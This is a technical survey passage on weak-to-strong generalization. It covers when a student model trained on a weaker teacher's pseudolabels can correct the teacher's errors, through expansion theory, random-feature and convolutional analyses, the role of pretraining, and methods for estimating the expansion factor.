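A large, randomly initialized network can fit almost any labels, including all of its teacher's, so its hypothesis class alone does little to stop it from copying the teacher's errors. Several recent papers nevertheless prove, without using a neighbourhood, that such a student can outperform its teacher. Others argue that students need pretraining, at least when they are language models. These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because the papers study different tasks and allow the student different amounts of data.

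### What each student can fit

A linear probe on frozen pretrained embeddings has the least freedom. Over the whole population, it can fit only labels that a flat boundary in the embedding space separates, and its predictions are consistent across nearby inputs that lie far enough from that boundary. Neighbourhoods defined by distance in that space therefore constrain it directly. Paraphrases do so if pretraining has placed them close together.

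A small training set constrains a linear probe much less. In Lang and colleagues' experiment, the SentenceBERT embeddings have 768 dimensions, and the probe was trained on roughly 1,200 covered reviews. By Cover's counting theorem, nearly every labelling of that many points can be fitted by some linear classifier, unless the points line up in special ways. With large enough weights, the probe could have memorized the teacher's mistakes. Presumably it did not because a sentiment direction in the embedding fits most of the labels with small weights, and because training stopped early.

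Fine-tuning changes the pretrained network's weights, so with enough steps the student can fit any labels and move any two inputs apart. Over a short run, though, its output changes almost linearly with its weights. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, therefore model fine-tuning as a linear fit on fixed features, which are the gradients of the output with respect to the weights at the pretrained starting point. If these features all lie in a low-dimensional subspace, ordinary least squares is enough to keep the student from overfitting. If they also vary slightly in all other directions, the student can use that variation to fit the teacher's noise, so it needs regularization or early stopping. Neighbours in the pretrained embedding thus constrain a fine-tuned student only while it stays close to its starting point.

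A network trained from random weights starts with an embedding that does not reflect meaning, so nothing makes it treat paraphrases alike. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, which gives it some consistency across small shifts of an image, but it can learn to label one photograph differently from all its crops. For this student, any neighbourhood has to come from the training procedure.

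### Memorization and how to prevent it

A network memorizes a wrong label by using details that only one training example has, such as the exact texture of the background in one photograph. A large network has enough weights to do this for every example. But at first, gradient descent favours patterns that many examples share, because all those examples push the weights in the same direction. If most examples with a pattern have correct pseudolabels, the student learns the pattern's true label first and disagrees with the teacher on the exceptions.

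With more training, the balance reverses. Under the usual logistic loss, each example's gradient is scaled by 1/(1 + e^z), where z is the student's confidence, taken as positive if it agrees with the pseudolabel and negative if it disagrees. This factor is 0.018 at z = 4 and 0.982 at z = −4, so a wrong pseudolabel that the student confidently disagrees with can affect the weights as much as about 55 correct ones that it confidently agrees with. The student then begins to memorize the wrong pseudolabel. Early stopping ends training before this happens. A penalty on large weights has a similar effect, since memorizing isolated examples usually takes larger weights than learning a shared pattern.

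Early stopping helps only if the student learns the truth before it learns the teacher's mistakes. The two-word rule reverses this order, because "incredible" occurs in every review that the rule labels positive. A student without pretraining would probably learn that word first, and stopping earlier would only produce a less confident version of the rule.

Consistency training makes memorization harder, because a student that copies a wrong label must give the same label to every augmentation of the example. But with a finite sample, the student may still be able to memorize. If no two training images are neighbours, it can surround each mislabelled image x with a small region of wrong labels that covers B(x), the set of x's augmentations and the points near them. It then fits every pseudolabel and is consistent at every training image. It is inconsistent only at the edges of these regions,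 which contain no training images. Wei and colleagues exclude such students with their generalization bound, which is informative only if the number of images is large relative to the size of the network's weights.

### Random features and the square of the teacher's error

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) show that a student can outperform its teacher merely by being larger. Both are random-feature networks, which have a first layer of fixed random weights and a trainable second layer. The teacher has few neurons and learns from true labels on the entire population, so its limited width is its only source of error. The student has many more neurons, starts with second-layer weights of zero and learns from the teacher's outputs. The task is regression on a target function f\*, scaled to have a mean square of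 1, and a model's error is its mean squared difference from f\*.

Geometry explains how much the student can gain. The teacher, whose error is L, is the best approximation to f\* that its neurons allow, so it is a projection of f\*. A projection with error L is the sum of (1 − L) · f\* and a part uncorrelated with f\*, whose mean square is L(1 − L). When L = 0.1, the missing tenth of f\* contributes 0.01 to the error and the uncorrelated part contributes 0.09. A student that kept the first part and dropped the second would have an error of L², or 0.01.

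Early stopping comes close to this because the student learns some components of the teacher's output sooner than others. By time t, a very wide student has learned a share 1 − exp(−ψt) of a component with eigenvalue ψ. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the components are spherical harmonics, which vary faster as their degree k increases. With ReLU neurons, ψ is on the order of d^−(k+1), so the student learns smooth components first. The uncorrelated part of the teacher's output lies mostly in high-degree components, which a narrow teacher cannot represent accurately.

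Suppose that d = 100, that f\* has degree 2, and that the teacher has d³ = 1,000,000 neurons. The teacher's error is then of the order of 1/d, or 1%. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, stop the student at

T = [log m + log(1/L)] / ψ,

where m is the number of the teacher's neurons and ψ is the eigenvalue for the degree of f\*. By then the student has learned all but about one part in 10⁸ of the degree-2 component. The next degree that matters is 4, because ReLU neurons have no component of degree 3. Its eigenvalue is about 10,000 times smaller, so the student has learned only about 0.2% of that component. The student's error is of the order of 0.01%. If training never stopped, the student would reproduce the teacher exactly.

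Medvedev and colleagues proved a bound of about L^1.49 for ReLU neurons and one close to L² for a simpler linear model, and their simulations gave exponents of 1.85 and 2.03 respectively. Oliveira and Paquette obtain L² for ReLU neurons as well, provided that f\* is a single harmonic of degree k and the teacher has more than about d^k neurons. They assume that the random features can be treated as Gaussian variables when calculating the errors. They have not proved this for a student trained on a teacher's outputs, but their simulations closely match the predictions. When f\* mixes several degrees, different components may require incompatible stopping times, and the improvement can be smaller. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* reports a related gain for random-feature models trained with a ridge penalty, which discourages large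 weights.

In this model, no stopping time can bring the student's error below L², so a teacher with L = 0.9 cannot produce a student with an error below 0.81. This limit applies to squared error and need not hold for classification. For example, a student that outputs 0.1 · f\* has a squared error of 0.81 but always gets the sign of f\* right. This may be why *Provable weak-to-strong generalization via benign overfitting* can prove that a student classifies accurately in some cases where the teacher's labels are barely better than guesses.

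### A convolutional network that learns its own features

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a student that trains its first layer. Each input consists of three patches in random order, two containing signals and one containing noise. An easy signal always points in the same direction for a given class. A hard signal can appear as ν or as −ν within the same class, so a linear filter that responds positively to one responds negatively to the other. The teacher is a linear convolutional network, and it does no better than chance on inputs with only hard signals. The student is a two-layer convolutional network with ReLU neurons and small random initial weights. It can use separate filters for ν and −ν.

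The student learns the hard signals from mixed inputs, which contain one signal of each kind. As with the overlap points described earlier, the teacher labels these correctly because of the easy signal. In a simulation with 40% easy-only, 30% hard-only and 30% mixed inputs, the teacher's accuracy was 85.1%. The student's result depended on the size of its training set:

- With 75 inputs, it fitted every pseudolabel and was about as accurate as the teacher on new inputs.
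- With 2,000 inputs, it ended up more accurate than the teacher on new inputs.
- With 20,000 inputs, it was almost perfect early in training but then lost accuracy.

For small training sets, Oh and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on

n p² ‖ν‖⁴ / (σ⁴ d),

where n is the number of training inputs, p the share of mixed inputs, ‖ν‖ the strength of the hard signal, σ the noise level and d the dimension of a patch. Above a certain constant, the fully trained student's error shrinks exponentially as this quantity grows. Below another constant, the error is at least 0.12 times the share of hard-only inputs. In the simulation, the quantity was about 0.5 for 75 inputs and 13.5 for 2,000.

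A fully trained student of this kind reproduces the teacher's mistakes on its training inputs, even if it classifies new inputs correctly. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. The student memorizes the noise patch of each mislabelled input, and because that noise never recurs, the memorized labels do little harm elsewhere. For large training sets, a separate theorem guarantees that a student stopped at a suitable time predicts the true label of every training input, including those the teacher got wrong. The theorem does not cover training beyond that point. Oh and colleagues attribute the later loss of accuracy to the growing influence of the wrong pseudolabels.

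They also tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each input showed two digits, both even or both odd, and the task was to say which. They dimmed the digits 4 through 9 to 2% of their brightness and surrounded all digits with noise. With 500 training inputs, the student's accuracy was 84.6%, below the teacher's 86.1%. With 1,000, the student scored 88.3% and the teacher 85.9%, and with 2,500, the student scored 86.6% and the teacher 85.9%. This rise and fall in the student's accuracy fits the theory, but its standard deviation was one to four points over five runs, so the fall may be due to chance.

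### What pretraining adds in theory

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse linear regression with a ridge penalty for both teacher and student. They show that a student without pretraining can outperform its teacher only if the teacher's penalty was too small. With 500 dimensions, 2,000 examples for each model and a noise variance of 1, their formulas give an error of 0.33 beyond the unavoidable noise for a teacher with no penalty. The best student trained on that teacher's labels has an error of 0.26. A teacher with the optimal penalty has an error of 0.24, which no student of this kind can improve on.

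A pretrained student can improve on its teacher. Moniri and Hassani represent pretraining by a direction that the student can use almost without penalty, and ζ measures how well this direction matches the target. At ζ = 0.68, the error falls only from 0.24 to about 0.22, but at ζ = 0.98 it can fall to about 0.09. A perfect match gives 0.06, the square of the teacher's error. As with random features, the student improves because it keeps the part of the teacher's output that points towards the target and drops the rest.

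Their third result concerns networks that learn features. The target depends on an easy direction and a hard one. After one gradient step from random weights, the teacher has learned only the easy direction. A student that has already learned the hard direction in pretraining can learn the easy one from the teacher in one step without losing the hard one. The theorem shows that the student's weights align with both directions but does not compare the two models' errors.

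Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, go further and call pretraining fundamentally necessary. In their model, the true label is f(v · x) for some hidden direction v, and the function f has no linear or quadratic trend. A random starting direction is almost perpendicular to v, and with such an f, training there gives almost no information about which way to move. If the number of samples grows in proportion to the dimension d, a randomly initialized student makes no progress in the limit of large d, even when it trains on true labels. Yao and colleagues represent pretraining by principal component analysis of unlabelled inputs, which finds the direction in which the inputs vary most. If that direction is close enough to v, training on the teacher's labels keeps the student close to v.

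Whether a random start fails depends on how much data the student gets. According to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026), ordinary gradient descent from a random start succeeds with about d^(p−1) samples, where p is the degree of the first informative term of f. For p = 3 and d = 1,000, that is about a million samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, whereas Yao and colleagues allow some fixed multiple of 1,000. A random start can therefore work for such tasks, but it needs many samples. The negative result does not apply to functions with a linear trend, such as ReLU.

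The guarantee for the pretrained student is also incomplete, because it limits the student's distance from v without proving that the teacher is further away. In simulations, students whose starting direction had a correlation of 0.7 or more with v quickly outperformed the teacher, then drifted back towards the teacher's error. A student that started with a correlation of 0.1 never outperformed the teacher. The temporary gain may have occurred because the students passed close to v on the way from their starting direction to the teacher's. If both directions have a correlation of 0.7 with v and their errors are unrelated, the direction halfway between them has a correlation of 0.81 with v.

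Awano and Suzuki assume less about pretraining. It gives their student an s-dimensional subspace that contains the target direction, but not the direction itself. The student then needs only about s^1.5 samples labelled by the teacher. With d = 10,000 and s = 100, that is about 1,000 samples, while any method without the subspace needs at least about 10,000 (again ignoring constants and logarithms). The student also keeps what it has learned for other tasks, while standard fine-tuning can erase directions similar to the target direction. But the teacher's own error limits how closely the student can match the target direction. The theorem therefore explains why a pretrained student learns quickly from a weak teacher, but it does not guarantee pseudolabel correction on the target task.

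### Experiments that vary the starting point

Yao and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test. The students were 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different stages of pretraining, and the teachers were smaller language models such as Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B. The task was to predict which responses people or an AI system had judged more helpful or more harmless. Each student trained on the teacher's labels for one pass through the data. Students in the same family shared an architecture, so they differed mainly in how much pretraining they had received.

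With the first 15 or so Pythia checkpoints, students essentially failed to outperform the teacher. Their accuracy then rose with further pretraining and levelled off with some fluctuation. On the harmlessness task, the accuracy of linear probes on the Pythia checkpoints explained about 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy. This is unsurprising because the students were also linear classifiers on the same frozen embeddings.

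The experiment does not test networks trained from scratch. Training changed only the final linear layer, so a student built on an early checkpoint could not improve its features. The results show that a probe needs good embeddings, which few would dispute, but not whether the same network could correct its teacher if all its weights were trainable and it had enough data.

There seems to be no comparable study for images, as the MNIST experiment uses only a randomly initialized student. A fair test would train all the weights of one architecture on the same pseudolabels, once from random weights and once from pretrained ones, at several training set sizes. Nobody appears to have published such a test for images or text.

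### Correction without expansion

Expansion is sufficient for correction when the student is consistent and fits most pseudolabels, but the random-feature results show that it is not necessary. They require no links between the teacher's mistakes and its correct answers. The student drops the teacher's errors because they vary too rapidly to learn in the time available. So the student may correct its teacher even if c is zero for some neighbourhood.

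We can sometimes find a suitable neighbourhood afterwards. In Oh and colleagues' setting, we can count two inputs as neighbours if they contain the same hard signal with the same sign. Neighbours then always have the same true label, and every bad point has good neighbours among the mixed inputs. In the simulation, easy-only inputs make up about 47% of the good points. At the teacher's error rate, Lang and colleagues' theorem allows a cut-off of up to about 52%, so we can set it above 47%. Every set that has to expand then contains some hard signals, and c is positive. This neighbourhood explains why correction is possible, but defining it requires knowing the signals, which nobody does for real photographs or reviews.

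The expansion theorems also assume that the student already fits most of the pseudolabels. They do not guarantee that training will produce such a student, and pretraining may be needed to get one. In Yao and colleagues' model, a randomly initialized student learns almost nothing about the target direction, even from true labels and no matter how well a neighbourhood expands.

Lang and colleagues' theorem applies to any student that meets its conditions, whatever the student's initial weights. The conditions therefore don't formally require pretraining, although Yao and colleagues also argue that they inherently depend on it. An image classifier trained from scratch may become consistent through augmentation and a consistency penalty. This is less plausible for text, because a network that has seen only a few thousand pseudolabelled reviews has had little chance to learn which sentences mean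 the same thing.

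## How can one measure whether a chosen neighbourhood expands?

Few people have measured the expansion factor c, so most judgements about neighbourhoods rest on plausibility. For pseudolabel correction, one can estimate the share of good points that lie in a set U by collecting good points and counting those in U. The share of bad points with a neighbour in U is much harder to estimate because most neighbours are missing from any dataset.

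Suppose the neighbours of each bad point make up one millionth of all good points. A sample of 10,000 good points then contains a neighbour of a given bad point only about 1% of the time. Counting neighbouring pairs in the sample would suggest that the good points reach 1% of the bad ones, although the full set of good points reaches all of them. The negative IMDb reviews that the two-word rule covers give about 90,000 pairs of a good and a bad review, but hardly any two reviewers will have written the same review in different words, so the count would be close to zero for every U. Widening the neighbourhood until reviews in the sample become neighbours would measure c for a different neighbourhood, probably with worse label agreement.

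### One neighbour for each bad point

Lang and colleagues avoid the problem with a neighbour oracle n, which takes a bad point x and returns a good neighbour n(x) of the same class. If n(x) lies in U, then x is a neighbour of a member of U, because the neighbour relation is symmetric. Therefore

P(N(U) | bad points) ≥ P(n(x) ∈ U | bad points).

To estimate the right-hand side, one runs the oracle on each collected bad point and counts how often the returned point lies in U. The returned points need not be typical good points, as long as they could occur in the data.

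The bound can be loose because x may have neighbours in U that the oracle did not return. In the example of the ten reviews in two groups of five, each bad review has four good neighbours, and the oracle returns one good review from each group. The other six good reviews also include neighbours of both bad reviews, but the oracle's estimate for that set is zero.

The sets in the theorem of Lang and colleagues contain only points that a student labels correctly and consistently. If such a set reaches a bad point x, the student must label x correctly too. If the student is also consistent at n(x), it labels n(x) correctly, so n(x) is in the set. The oracle therefore misses a reachable bad point x only when the student is inconsistent at n(x).

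If a student is consistent everywhere, any oracle that finds a good neighbour for every bad point gives the same ratio, which is the student's accuracy on the bad points divided by its accuracy on the good ones. The measurement only restates how much the student corrected, and anyone with the true labels could have computed the student's error directly. Measuring c is more useful when it predicts how other students in the hypothesis class will behave.

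Consistency limits the measurement in two further ways. First, one has to decide which points belong in U, but sampling neighbours can prove only that a student is inconsistent at a point, not that it is consistent there. Second, the lenient version of the theorem needs robust expansion, which depends on the weight of each link. An oracle shows only that a link exists, so measuring robust expansion would require sampling neighbours in proportion to their probability in the data.

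### Oracles for images, texts and embeddings

Any oracle has to return an input that is a neighbour of x, has the same true label, receives a correct pseudolabel and could occur in the data. If the search fails, x should count as unreached, because dropping such points from the sample would inflate c.

For augmentations, the simplest oracle crops or recolours a misclassified photograph until the teacher labels it correctly, and a person then checks that the class has not changed. If the permitted augmentations include leaving an image unchanged, the altered photograph counts as a neighbour under Wei and colleagues' definition. But it may not be a picture anyone would take, especially after a strong colour change.

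A second approach would keep a crop of the photograph and have an image generator draw new surroundings, so the two pictures share that crop exactly. If the crop shows a car's wheel, the generator might draw a bus around it. It might also draw common scenes too often and miss neighbours in unusual ones. The BigGAN search avoided some of these problems by treating the generator's own output as the population.

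Resampling paraphrases is another risk, besides the changes of meaning and the biased filter that could affect the IMDb oracle. The sampling theory of Lang and colleagues assumes a deterministic oracle fixed before training the students. If an experimenter kept drawing paraphrases until the student labelled one correctly, the estimate would in principle still be a valid lower bound for that student's set, but the theory would no longer control its sampling error.

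With embedding distance, neighbours are hard to find, though a candidate is easy to check. One can search a large collection of texts for good points within the radius r of x. Any found are real neighbours, but there may be none. One can also move the embedding of x towards a region of good points, but the result may not be the embedding of any text. For images, one can adjust the pixels until the embedding reaches that region, but the image may look like noise and have practically no chance of occurring in the data. A more promising method is to generate paraphrases of x and keep those within r. One must still check their labels, because the embeddings of a sentence and its negation can be very close.

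If the student is a linear probe on the same embedding and the radius is small, it will nearly always give x and n(x) the same label, so the estimate is again close to the ratio of the student's own accuracies. Measuring distance in a separate model's embedding makes the test more informative.

### From one set to the worst set

The full estimate of Lang and colleagues takes five steps:

1. Collect n_A points from the target set A and n_B points from the starting set B, all with true labels. For pseudolabel correction, A contains the bad points and B the good ones.
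2. Run the oracle once on every point collected from A and store the results.
3. For a set U, compute the share p̂ of these results that lie in U.
4. Compute the share q̂ of the points collected from B that lie in U, and divide to get ĉ(U) = p̂/q̂.
5. Find the smallest ĉ(U) among all sets in the family that are larger than the cut-off q, with a small allowance for sampling error.

For example, if a student correctly labels 80% of the oracle's results and 90% of the good points, its set has a ratio of 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89.

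The last step is the difficult one, because checking exactly whether all subsets expand is coNP-complete, as Lang and colleagues note, citing a 1981 result on graphs. A single bad subset proves that a graph fails to expand, and anyone can check it quickly by counting its neighbours. No comparably short proof is known for graphs that do expand. A fast method that worked for every graph would also solve many other problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable, such as checking whether a logical formula is always true. Trying every subset is infeasible, since 900 good reviews have about 10²⁷¹ subsets.

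The theorem requires expansion only for the sets that some student can generate. These are far fewer than all possible sets, but still too many to list. On 20,000 points, linear probes with 768 dimensions can produce up to about 10¹⁴²² different labellings, compared with 10⁶⁰²⁰ for unrestricted classifiers. Lang and colleagues leave open whether one can check expansion on the student-generated sets efficiently.

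Lang and colleagues therefore retrained their probe on five random subsets of the data and reported the lowest of the five ratios. If the five students were independent draws from those that training could produce, one could say with 95% confidence only that at most 45% of such students have a lower ratio than the reported one. Lowering that figure to 1% would take about 300 students, which is practical for linear probes because one has to compute the embeddings only once. The five students were also more alike than independent draws would be, since two random subsets with 80% of the data each share on average 80% of their examples.

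The reported value is neither a lower nor an upper bound on c, because the oracle and the search err in opposite directions. For any fixed set, the oracle can understate expansion, because it may miss neighbours. The search can overstate the minimum, because the five students may not generate the worst set. For example, a reported 0.8 is too high if the oracle misses few neighbours and a sixth student would have had a ratio of 0.4, but it may be too low if the five students include the worst one. Random noise adds a slight downward bias, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to fall below the lowest true value.

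### How much data the guarantee needs

The preprint by Lang and colleagues includes a theorem, D.1, that limits how far sampling error can inflate the estimate for any set in the family. Suppose every set contains at least a share q̄ of B. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every set satisfies

ĉ(U) − c(U) ≤ 4(4 + √γ) · √{ [V log(2em/V) + log(8/δ)] / (n_A q̄²) }.

Here c(U) is the ratio that the same oracle would give on the whole population, m is n_A + n_B, and γ is n_B q̄/n_A. V is the VC dimension of the family, the largest number of points that its sets can divide in every possible way. For binary students, Lang and colleagues prove that the sets of mistakes have a VC dimension no larger than that of the hypothesis class. (The proof does not consider what happens when one keeps only the consistent points.)

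A linear probe on 768 dimensions has a VC dimension of 769, counting the intercept. With 10,000 points on each side, a minimum set size q̄ of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first term in the square brackets is about 3,808 and the second about 5. Dividing their sum by n_A q̄² = 100 and taking the square root gives 6.2. The factor in front is 17.3, so the permitted error is about 107.

This gives no guarantee. A set with at least a tenth of the good points cannot have a true ratio above 10, and all the factors measured on IMDb were below 1.

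The formula also appears to be wrong, because it omits a factor γ that is in the exponent in the last step of the proof. Restoring it replaces n_A q̄² with n_A γ q̄², which equals n_B q̄³. If n_B stays fixed while n_A grows, q̂ still comes from the same n_B points and gets no more accurate. The stated bound shrinks to zero in this case but the corrected one does not, which supports the correction.

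With the correction, the permitted error in the example rises from 107 to about 337. Reducing it to 0.1 would require about 520 billion points on each side, or 47 billion according to the stated formula. Larger sets help, but even if every set contained at least 90% of the good points, the corrected bound with 10,000 points on each side would still be about 14.

The true sampling error is probably far smaller, because the theorem has to cover every linear probe and every possible data distribution. Hoeffding's inequality gives a much tighter bound for a fixed student and fresh test data. With 10,000 points on each side, p̂ and q̂ are both within 0.015 of their true values with 95% confidence, so the ratio for the student with shares of 0.8 and 0.9 lies between 0.86 and 0.92. With 300 students trained in advance, the range for a student with those shares widens only to between 0.84 and 0.94.

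To explain one student's error, it is enough to measure expansion on the set that student generates, because the proof of the correction theorem uses only that set. The minimum over the hypothesis class is needed only to guarantee something about students not yet trained.

The IMDb experiment had much less data, with about 100 bad negative reviews. For a single student, sampling error could shift the measured factor of 0.85 by about 0.08 in either direction. That would change the bound on the student's error by little more than 0.01, so the missing inconsistency term is a greater concern than the sample size.

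### Classifier errors as a measure of overlap

One can also estimate, without finding any neighbours, how strongly augmentation connects two groups of images. In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to tell augmented images of two groups apart, and used the error on new augmented images as the estimate. If both groups often produce the same augmented image, even the best classifier must often guess. When the groups are equally common, the best classifier's error is half of the probability that their distributions of augmented images share, from 0% for no overlap to 50% for complete overlap.

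They studied domain adaptation, in which a model learns from labelled images in one domain, such as photographs, and must classify images in another, such as sketches. They used two datasets. The version of DomainNet they chose has 40 classes in four styles: photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art. Living-17 has 17 classes of animals from ImageNet, and its two domains contain different kinds of the same animal. For example, one domain might show gibbons and the other gorillas, all labelled "ape".

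The table gives the classifiers' average error for three types of comparison. Some classifiers were networks trained from scratch, one was a fine-tuned version of CLIP, and the rest were linear classifiers on frozen embeddings from SwAV, a contrastive method.

| Dataset and classifier | Different class, same domain | Same class, different domain | Different class and domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17, from scratch | 21.4% | 36.6% | 19.6% |
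| Living-17, SwAV | 2.1% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| DomainNet, from scratch | 32.9% | 27.4% | 25.1% |
| DomainNet, SwAV | 7.0% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| DomainNet, fine-tuned CLIP | 1.4% | 4.6% | 0.5% |

The theory of Shen and colleagues requires augmentation to be less likely to change both class and domain than to change only one of them, so the last column should be the lowest, as it is in every row. They prove that when this requirement holds, contrastive pretraining lets a classifier trained on one domain work on the other. The proof is for a simplified random graph in which images of the same class and domain are the most strongly connected.

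The sizes of the errors are much harder to interpret. On DomainNet, the last column falls from 25.1% to 0.5% when fine-tuned CLIP replaces a network trained from scratch, although the images come from the same groups. The networks trained from scratch had few training examples, and Shen and colleagues treat these networks' errors only as relative estimates. Even the order of the first two columns depends on the classifier.

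No classifier can have a lower error than the best possible one, so a trained classifier's error gives an upper limit on overlap, apart from sampling error. This is useful for label agreement, which requires that different classes rarely share a view. The CLIP result suggests that two DomainNet classes in the same style overlap very little on average. Expansion instead requires a lower limit on the connections within a class. The 36.6% for Living-17 may reflect real overlap between gibbons and gorillas or a poorly trained network.

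The estimates do help predict how well contrastive pretraining works. Across 12 combinations of training and test domains in DomainNet, a formula based on two ratios of these errors explained 78% of the variation in SwAV's accuracy, after an adjustment for the difficulty of each test domain. The more important ratio compares the last two columns of the table. Its fitted exponent is 14.9, so a 1% error in that ratio changes the prediction by about 15%. The ratio is also the same when the training and test domains are swapped, so the 12 combinations contain only six distinct values.

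Shen and colleagues give stronger evidence from an experiment on four Living-17 classes, because they changed the connections directly. They pretrained only on the images whose domain a classifier could identify most confidently, leaving out those that might link the two domains. Accuracy on the second domain was 4 to 16 points lower than after pretraining on random subsets of the same size.

None of this measures c, because the groups are classes and domains and there is no weak teacher. One could adapt the method by training a classifier to tell augmented good points from augmented bad points of the same class. A very low error would show that the two groups seldom share a view. This would be a reason to doubt that augmentation can connect them in practice, even if rare shared views still made some of them neighbours. A high error would be encouraging, but showing that the connections exist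 would still require an oracle.
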